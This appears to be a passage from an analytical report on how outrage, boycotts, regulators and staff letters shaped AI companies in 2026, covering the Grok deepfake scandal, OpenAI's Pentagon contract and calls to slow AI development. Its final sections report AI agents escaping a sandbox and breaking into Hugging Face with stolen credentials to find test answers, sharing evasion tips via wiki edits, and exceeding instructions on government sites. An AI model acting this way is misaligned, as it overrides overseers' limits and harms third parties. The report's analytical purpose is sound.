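X announced the second restriction late on the day California announced its investigation. A few hours is very little time to design and approve a new policy, so Ofcom's investigation and the Asian blocks are more likely causes. The European Commission opened its formal investigation too late for it to have caused either restriction, but the Commission had already called the images illegal and told X to keep its documents about Grok.

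### Whether the restrictions worked

The first restriction greatly reduced the number of images on X, but free users could still get around it with the "edit image" button or Grok's separate app or website. After the second restriction, Grok's public account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis, although it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

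Grok's private responses had changed much less. Nine Reuters reporters gave it clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often warning that the person had not consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said that the person was particularly vulnerable. In late January it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), a drop that could be due to chance. The reporters gave the same or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused, so Grok's makers could evidently have blocked them too.

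Grok had stopped publicly posting sexualised images in large numbers, which spared people from finding such pictures of themselves under their own posts. But critics wanted Grok to stop making the pictures at all, and in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that it was still hosting them.

### Downloads and advertisers

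Grok gained users during the outcry. Molla reports in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that it was 44th on Apple's list of top apps the day after Christmas and fourth by the time X introduced the first restriction. Average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period in December. On 6 January, X's head of product said, without mentioning the images, that the network had just had its highest engagement ever.

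Some of the new users may not have come to undress people in images, since news coverage had made Grok better known and Musk was promoting a new version. The first restriction may even have helped the app, because people who could no longer make images for free on X could still do so in the app. Still, there is no sign that customers punished xAI in January.

Monthly downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to Social Media Today, which linked the fall to the restrictions. Fading curiosity could also explain much of it. If January's total was about 72% above December's, December had roughly 12 million downloads, so April's total was below the level before January's rise. This comparison is crude because the figures come from different analytics firms. Any part of the fall that the restrictions caused was a cost of caution (C in the cost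 model), not a penalty for the scandal. X's number of European users fell by almost 15% in the second half of 2025, before the scandal.

Popular Information found 37 large companies still advertising on X on 12 January, including Amazon, Google and Apple. It asked each one whether it was concerned, and none would comment. Advertisers might have been expected to react more strongly than users, since companies dislike having their names next to sexual images of children. In late 2023, more than 100 had suspended advertising on X after Musk endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Those suspensions cost X up to $75 million.

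Fear of Musk is one explanation for why advertisers stayed on X. In 2024 he sued an advertisers' association and several brands, claiming that they had illegally conspired to boycott X, which made leaving riskier. The Media Leader's *Inside the Grok CSAM scandal* describes how two large advertising groups later agreed under pressure to spend money on X. The US competition regulator also approved a merger between two such groups on condition that they did not steer advertising away from publishers because of political views. Individual clients can still leave X, but the merged group cannot organise a joint departure.

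X also had less advertising left to lose. Its leading advertisers spent about 50% less there in 2025 than in 2022, according to an estimate in Digiday's *More focused on advertising than ever before*. The companies most averse to controversy had perhaps already left or cut their budgets. The list of 37 does not show whether any of them quietly reduced spending in January.

### Why staff stayed quiet

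xAI's staff published no open letter, and nobody is known to have resigned publicly over the images while they were spreading. Safety teams at X had earlier warned managers, privately and repeatedly, that the company's AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin.

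The same investigation suggests why nobody said so in public. For most of 2025 xAI's safety team had only two or three members, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens, so the employees most likely to object were few. In early December, before the flood of images began, three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving. Several former employees spoke to the newspaper only anonymously because they feared for their careers.

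Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to speak to its leaders about safety. If his account is true, his colleagues had recently seen that raising safety concerns could get them fired.

Two co-founders and at least six researchers left xAI in early 2026. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reported that one of them, Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety work, thanked Musk in his public farewell. But in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, former employees described widespread disillusion with sexual content and the lack of safety standards. Musk said that some of the departures were part of a restructuring. Employees who thank the company's leadership as they leave put little pressure on the company,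 whatever their reasons for leaving.

### Public anger and legal threats

On one reading, only the threat of blocks and fines made the company act. Musk joked about the images, and xAI answered journalists with the stock phrase "Legacy Media Lies". The reactions of customers, advertisers and staff were costing it almost nothing. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block a service.

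The restrictions support this reading, because a company responding mainly to disgust would have had little reason to leave Grok's app so open. X promised to block sexualised images within Grok on X only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", and US users could still make them in the app. British law was also weakest on the app. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers images that people share with other users, but generally not those that a chatbot makes for one person in private. Ofcom therefore could not investigate whether the separate Grok service had broken the law by creating illegal images.

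However, X blocked Grok's public account from making such edits worldwide, not just where the law required it. Ofcom had pointed out that British law did not oblige X to restrict what people in other countries could see. X may have been embarrassed, or may have found a single worldwide rule simpler. Three US senators had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and although neither company did, X may have worried that they would.

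The other interpretation is that outrage prompted the regulators to act. X had been required to deal with illegal content under British law since March 2025. A worker on Grok's image generator told the Washington Post that requests to undress people were already common that spring, and that Grok complied about 90% of the time. A June post about the problem received more than 27 million views. Yet Ofcom opened its investigation only in January 2026, after what it called "widespread reports". Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the European Commission also waited until the images had become a worldwide scandal, although X had submitted three annual risk reports that never mentioned Grok.

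Regulators may have been responding to the harm itself, since Grok was suddenly producing far more images. The effect of anger alone can't be observed either, because France objected two days after Musk's bikini post. But journalists, researchers and victims made the harm hard to overlook, and politicians had an obvious reason to respond to a furious public. The best explanation is that public anger made governments act quickly, and xAI gave way because of the powers those governments held. In the cost model, outrage worked almost entirely through R, the added risk of regulation.

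Ofcom also got a smaller concession from X, which shows that a regulator can get results without a fresh outcry. It found that some users could see pornography without proving they were adults, a fault not directly connected with the reports about Grok. X changed its system immediately when Ofcom raised the problem, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). But Ofcom found the fault through an investigation that the Grok scandal had prompted.

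### The legal cases by December 2026

Governments quickly opened investigations but have been slow to finish them. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's handling of illegal content. It had made no finding by then, and promised another update before the end of the year. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation of X and xAI in February. In the same week, creating or asking for an intimate image of someone without their consent became a crime in Britain.

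The European Commission had also not reached a decision in its investigation by early December. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok as part of its own service, and notes that one of X's reports had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The US government is pressing the Commission to enforce its platform rules less strictly, which may make a large penalty politically difficult. The EU has meanwhile banned AI tools for undressing people, effective the same week.

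In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent such images. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued the company on 15 January, according to *Grok sexual deepfake scandal*. She had said that users altered photographs of her, including one taken when she was 14. Other plaintiffs accuse xAI of training Grok on child sexual abuse material and of leaving out standard safeguards. French prosecutors are investigating whether Musk encouraged the controversy to raise the value of his company.

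So far, xAI has mostly responded to the threat of penalties rather than to actual ones. Vergnolle warns that if the Commission cannot secure meaningful consequences over images of children, the clearest case of illegality, it will struggle with more disputed harms. Other AI companies would also have less reason to take the next investigation seriously.

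## The ChatGPT boycott over OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026

Few customers seem to have left Grok over the images it made. A month later, OpenAI's military contract provoked the largest consumer reaction to an AI company's conduct. On Friday 27 February 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon. The next day Americans deleted the ChatGPT app about four times as often as the day before, and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose to first place in Apple's US App Store. By Monday OpenAI was rewriting part of the agreement. But it kept the contract, and there is no sign that it lost more than a small fraction of its users.

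### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Pentagon, on terms that ruled out "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept that term, and Amodei refused on the 26th, according to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without a human, and that AI could assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

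The Pentagon feared depending on a supplier that might refuse its requests. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that the question made him wonder what would happen if the software refused to work during the next operation and "left our people at risk". His worry was sensible and a good reason to find a second supplier.

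Before the deadline, the Pentagon threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label usually meant for foreign adversaries, or to use emergency powers to make it supply Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called this position "incoherent" because the first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. On 27 February, President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors not to do business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March.

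### What the app data show

Most newspapers repeated figures from Sensor Tower, a market research firm that estimates app usage. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the firm's estimates for the United States. Each number below is a change from the day before.

| | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February | Sunday 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | not given | +295% | not given |
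| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −5% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% | −5% |
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | not given |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +8% |

The 295% rise was a real spike, since the average daily change over the previous month was 9%. But Sensor Tower did not say how many people deleted the app, so the number could still be small. If one user in 1,000 deletes ChatGPT on a normal day, a 295% rise would mean that about four in 1,000 did so on the Saturday. Uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's level over the four days to 3 March, which in this example would add up to eight extra users per 1,000, or 0.8%. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people who delete it can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

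The fall in downloads was smaller than it looked. Downloads had risen by 14% on the Friday, so the 13% drop only took them back to about Thursday's level, and after Sunday's fall they were roughly 6% below it. Daily users probably fell partly because fewer people work at weekends. ChatGPT's US daily users were only 2% lower than a week earlier, and worldwide they rose by 3% on the Monday.

Claude's downloads roughly doubled in two days, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's in the United States for the first time. Anthropic said more than a million people a day were signing up that week, according to Fortune (2026). Some of them were probably reacting to Anthropic's refusal rather than to OpenAI's contract, because Claude's downloads jumped by 37% on the Friday, and most of that day had passed before OpenAI announced anything. An app's App Store rank also reflects new downloads more than how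 many people use it. Claude had ranked 124th in late January and was already in the twenties by 22 February, so most of its climb came before Hegseth's deadline.

ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. Claude's US daily users rose by about 27% over the three days. If the 60-to-1 ratio held in the United States and all of those new users had left ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.5% of its US audience. Customers who switch can therefore greatly benefit a small rival while barely affecting the company they leave.

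### Who joined QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the best-known boycott campaign, began in January, before the Pentagon contract. Its first grievances were political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the US immigration enforcement agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applications. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* put early pledges at about 17,000. An archived copy of QuitGPT's website from early February shows that the campaign promised to end the boycott when OpenAI's executives stopped all donations to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund.

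During February the campaign claimed 700,000 participants, although organisers said that only tens of thousands had signed up to give up subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. By 2 March it claimed 1.5 million (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*), and the figure soon reached 2.5 million. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this total included people who had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or merely shared news of the boycott. TechRounder found that the campaign had estimated the total from website signatures, social media shares and app data.

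ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time. Even if all 2.5 million had been users and had left for good, that would have been fewer than three in every 1,000. Most users pay nothing, so the share of revenue lost could have been smaller or larger, depending on how many subscribers left. If all 2.5 million had been subscribers paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or about 3% of the $20 billion in annualised revenue it had reached by the end of 2025. If 200,000 had been subscribers, the loss would have been $48 million a year. Losing free users saves OpenAI some computing power but also shrinks its audience, which matters to advertisers and investors.

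In Hirschman's terms, QuitGPT addressed the main weakness of exit by telling OpenAI why its customers were leaving. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in the App Store, which rose by 775% on the Saturday, had the same effect. But the aims stated on QuitGPT's website differed somewhat from those of its new supporters. Changing a contract would have done little for someone who objected to Brockman's donations, and ending the donations would not have satisfied someone worried about surveillance.

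### The staff letter

Employees had made a more precise demand before OpenAI signed. The open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. It argued that because the Pentagon was negotiating with each company separately, each had a reason to give in if it expected the other to do so. The signatories hoped to make refusing less risky by showing managers that staff at both companies felt the same way.

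Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that more than 200 people had signed the open letter by 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total eventually came close to 1,000. At the time of Engadget's count, perhaps 60 signatories were from OpenAI, far fewer than the 747 who had threatened to leave the company in November 2023, and they were making an appeal rather than a threat.

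Altman had told staff in a memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. Managers and signatories disagreed about whether a contract for "all lawful purposes" could protect those limits, though not obviously about the limits themselves. After the agreement, employees questioned it in public. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on 7 March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI had already changed the contract by then, so her resignation can't have caused the change, though managers may have feared resignations like it.

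In March, some Google and OpenAI employees signed a court brief, in a personal capacity, supporting their competitor Anthropic. Fortune (2026) called this an unusual show of solidarity. Google's managers nevertheless accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work in April.

### How OpenAI changed the contract

OpenAI never published the full contract, but its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains extracts from the original text and the wording that the two sides added on 2 March. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defence Department.

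| Subject | Original extracts | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional "domestic surveillance" of them |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The ban on deliberate tracking and monitoring covers it |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | The Pentagon has "affirmed" that they will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement |
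| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No published change |

The new surveillance wording is better than the old. Almost any monitoring programme has some constraints, so a ban on "unconstrained monitoring" might have forbidden very little. The clause on purchased data also addresses the loophole that lets agencies legally buy personal data from brokers.

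The added text left several gaps. It applies only to "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, but American agencies that lawfully collect foreigners' messages also pick up many messages to and from Americans. Lawyers could argue for years about whether searching that material with AI would count as intentional domestic surveillance. The new text also has to be "consistent with applicable laws", which could mean either that it adds to those laws or that it goes no further than they do. The assurance about the NSA appears in OpenAI's description, not in the contract language it quoted.

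On weapons, OpenAI relied mostly on technical limits. The company said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and have engineers with security clearance involved. In its view, a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract did not allow. That would rule out a drone that has to work without a connection, but it would not obviously stop a model in a data centre from selecting targets for a connected drone. The contractual limit depends on the Pentagon's own policy, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that later changes in law or policy would not loosen its terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed.

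Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the new language dealt with questions the original had left open, according to TechRadar. But he added that the world should not have to rely on trusting AI companies or intelligence agencies. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought secrecy would severely limit what anyone could learn about the effects of military AI. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's confused messages had raised further doubts about how far it would go along with the government.

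Shoker's objection matters most for the cost model. d is close to 1 when a chatbot flatters people, but it may be close to 0 on a classified network. OpenAI says it can check whether the Pentagon is respecting the company's limits and can end the contract if the Pentagon isn't. Outsiders cannot verify either claim, and an employee with clearance who revealed a violation might go to prison.

### Why OpenAI changed it

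Altman approached Michael about new terms after the backlash had started (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the change followed within three days of the original agreement. Altman wrote "We shouldn't have rushed" (eWeek, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*) and admitted that the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (City AM, *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*).

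It is harder to tell whether customers or staff mattered more. The Decoder mentions both, and notes that Altman's public post about the new clauses was a message he had first written for employees, which suggests that staff were at least an important part of the audience. Employees had raised the issue before the contract existed, they could argue about its specific wording, and each of them was worth far more to OpenAI than a subscriber. But the 295% one-day rise in uninstalls was widely reported by Monday, and managers had to decide how to respond before they could know that the numbers would stay small.

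OpenAI said that the Pentagon had always shared its view of domestic surveillance and that the additions only made this explicit. If so, the additions were not a concession. But on 28 February the company had said it was confident that the original contract could not permit mass surveillance, and Brown's comment implies that the first text did leave a gap. Most likely, OpenAI signed a loosely drafted agreement in a hurry and public pressure made it go back for better terms.

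OpenAI is not known to have lost any expected revenue by adding those terms, and it kept the business that Anthropic had lost. The Pentagon also had a reason to be flexible, since it had just ordered out one major supplier and could not easily risk a dispute with another in the same week. Critics who wanted clearer limits on surveillance got part of what they asked for, while those who wanted OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's terms, including the staff who signed the letter, got nothing. No one has reported that OpenAI has since withdrawn the added clauses, but the contract is secret, so outsiders could not easily find out.

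### Whether customers stayed with Claude

Anthropic's gains lasted well beyond March, but the boycott explains only part of them. The clearest monthly data comes from Ramp, which manages business expenses and can see which AI firms its American customers pay.

| 2026 | Share of businesses paying Anthropic | Share paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | 34.4% |
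| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |

The figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, *How did Anthropic do it?* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, with OpenAI's February share and both companies' March shares calculated from the monthly changes. OpenAI's share fell in February, but it signed the contract only in the last day or so of that month. Its share recovered slightly in March, at the height of the boycott, although one would expect a fall if companies were cancelling in protest. Anthropic made its biggest monthly gain in March, so the publicity may have brought in new business customers, but many of them kept paying OpenAI as well. Ramp counts a business as a customer whether it spends $20 or $2 million, and Ramp's clients are not typical of all American companies.

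EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that Indagari, a firm that analyses card payments by about 28 million Americans, found the steepest growth in new Claude subscribers between late January and the end of February. The dispute with the Pentagon was in the news for part of that time. But Anthropic had also released new products and run a Super Bowl advertisement, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions* mentions as another possible cause. In June The Next Web (2026) reported that the number of consumers paying for Claude had grown by about 75% since January. Evidently not everyone who joined in early March had left by summer, although the data don't show who joined for moral reasons.

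The French wine boycott faded within about six months. Claude's growth lasted longer, partly because it didn't depend on users staying angry. Someone who tried Claude in protest could keep using it because they liked it. That helps Anthropic but weakens the signal to OpenAI, which could reasonably conclude that it was losing customers to a good product and should respond with a better one.

### The court cases

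Anthropic's refusal was expensive. The company says the government's measures cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), though Anthropic had an interest in a high figure because it was suing over the damage. It would be hard to make up even $2 billion a year through new consumer subscriptions. At $20 a month, Anthropic would need more than eight million additional subscribers, and outside estimates of its total consumer audience, most of it presumably not paying, ranged from 18 to 30 million. Growth in business sales may have covered the loss, but Anthropic would probably have had much of that growth anyway.

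Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first designation was "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but not to use the dispute to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business.

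The government was divided. A few days after the ruling, a senior Pentagon official insisted that the Anthropic blacklist still stood, despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases, which covers the risk that somebody might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. The majority held that this could include a supplier with good motives. Anthropic said it could not turn Claude off remotely, but the judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. They accepted that Anthropic's views on AI safety were protected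 speech, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for those views.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its conditions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and being declared a security threat. Google was in a similar position when it negotiated its classified agreement in April.

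The designation remains in force for Pentagon systems and for contractors' work on them. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not answered by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

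### The pledge Anthropic dropped in the same week

On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the policy had committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them. The new version replaced that commitment with a promise to delay development only if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular reports on the risks of its models, a public list of safety goals and, in some cases, outside review.

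Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone for the company to stop while competitors continued. In its written explanation, Anthropic argued that if the most careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. It also wrote that the science of testing models had proved too uncertain to show clearly when a danger threshold had been crossed, that governments had shown little interest in regulation, and that one company could not achieve some of the strictest security measures alone.

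Chris Painter of METR, the non-profit that tracks safety frameworks, found the change understandable but worrying. He feared that without a fixed threshold, danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm. A more basic objection is that competition was always the most likely reason for breaking the pledge, so a pledge that gives way to competition offers little protection when it is needed. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause might achieve nothing is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when the company made the promise and benefited from the trust it earned.

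There is no evidence that Anthropic weakened the policy to please the Pentagon. Time reported that the company had been reconsidering it for months, and the policy concerned the dangers of powerful models in general, not the uses that Hegseth wanted to allow. Anthropic gave up a limit in the policy to avoid falling behind, but it accepted a heavy loss rather than drop its limit on those uses.

Customers seem to have reacted only to the first. Some people may have left Claude over the pledge without being noticed among the millions who were joining, but no boycott of Anthropic formed and its growth continued. Anthropic announced the change itself and the press covered it, but the issue was not salient to customers. Nearly everyone can imagine the government spying on them or a machine deciding to kill someone. To be angry about the scaling policy, a customer had to know what it had promised,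 understand the conditions in the new version and believe that a catastrophe was likely enough for the difference to matter.

Politics also drew attention to the refusal. Many Americans already disliked Trump, and QuitGPT had spent a month telling them to leave ChatGPT because of its executives' links to him. Downloading Claude let them take a side. Nobody had built a similar campaign around pauses in AI training, and the people who cared most about such pauses tended to be researchers and policy specialists, who were too few to affect sales.

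Customers who objected to OpenAI's contract could switch to Anthropic, which had refused one, but those who objected to Anthropic's new policy had no better option. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor did so first.

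## Staff calls to slow AI development, July to December 2026

Customers took little notice when Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause training, but on 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI development. On 8 September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew over 100 million views. Four days later Dario Amodei and Sam Altman called for slower development and promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. By December Anthropic had begun to keep this promise, while OpenAI had offered something narrower. Staff probably affected the timing of the two leaders' statements, but managers had a separate reason to act because AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer.

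### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had only recently released, and a stronger research model had both escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

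The victim noticed, so the chance of detection was high. OpenAI did not disclose an earlier episode until outside researchers found it. In that episode, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to share tips on evading restrictions. Anthropic reported two incidents of its own in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

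### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The signatories warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Their only request, in the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't specify the tools, but one example would be a way for the United States and China to check that neither was secretly training a more powerful model.

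Nobody had to slow AI development yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The list had 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that a GitHub user saved (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*). It had 1,224 the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 by 2 August. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes found 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind division (1.9%). The percentages are rough because they rely on staff totals from LinkedIn. Almost nobody from xAI signed.

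Executives also signed the statement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed as well. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording before it came out, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

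A petition that the chief executive signs and the company helps to write can't put much pressure on that company. One reader of Mowshowitz's article commented that staff letters work when they put pressure on management, as the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return did, but doubted that this one would persuade a government unwilling to share control of a military technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful to officials, who often don't know which problems matter and need a way to justify acting. Both may be right. In September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

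The statement could still affect the companies indirectly. Executives who have publicly asked for a way to slow down will find it awkward to oppose one later. Signing also let employees see how many colleagues shared their worries, which matters to anyone thinking of raising an objection at work. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous, so some people apparently thought signing was risky even though their bosses had signed.

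The organisers gained broad support, including from powerful people, by choosing a weak request. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called the statement progress but complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that stronger wording would have been more accurate, but thought that a word like "stop" would have lost many signatures. Powerful supporters could sign because the request did not require their companies to give anything up.

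### The training pauses

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause covered some of its training and lasted two weeks. At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon and had signed the statement wondered publicly whether this was a "success story" for the statement.

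The staff statement probably did not cause the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories had not asked for a pause, and in the week they published the statement, Altman was already saying that the break-in had forced OpenAI to stop some training. Some outside experts also believed that the break-in had crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, at which the company had pledged to pause development, but OpenAI did not confirm this. If the experts were right, that earlier pledge may have had more influence than the statement. At Anthropic, the incidents and the statement came within the same few days, so the timing doesn't show which led to the pause, but the company attributed it to the incidents.

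OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites that summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. OpenAI later said this pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, so it began five days before the announcement.

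Three days after that announcement, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. This was the clearest case of staff influencing a particular decision, and it involved no petition. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was worried about unauthorised behaviour. Delaying a product costs a company more than endorsing a statement. But managers also had a reason to look careful, because AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day.

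### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. He said their staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt."

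Many people suspect that such warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. Coxon had an unusually good answer to that suspicion. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, and that staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to go public at a value of around a trillion dollars, so he may have given up a lot of money.

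A protest is more credible when it requires a sacrifice, because fewer people will join it without meaning it. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 researchers are alarmed. If signing a petition requires no sacrifice, all 20 might sign, along with 40 others who want to please colleagues or seem responsible. A third of the signatures would come from alarmed people. If speaking out means resigning and losing shares, perhaps four of the alarmed researchers and one of the others would do it, so four-fifths of those who spoke out would be alarmed.

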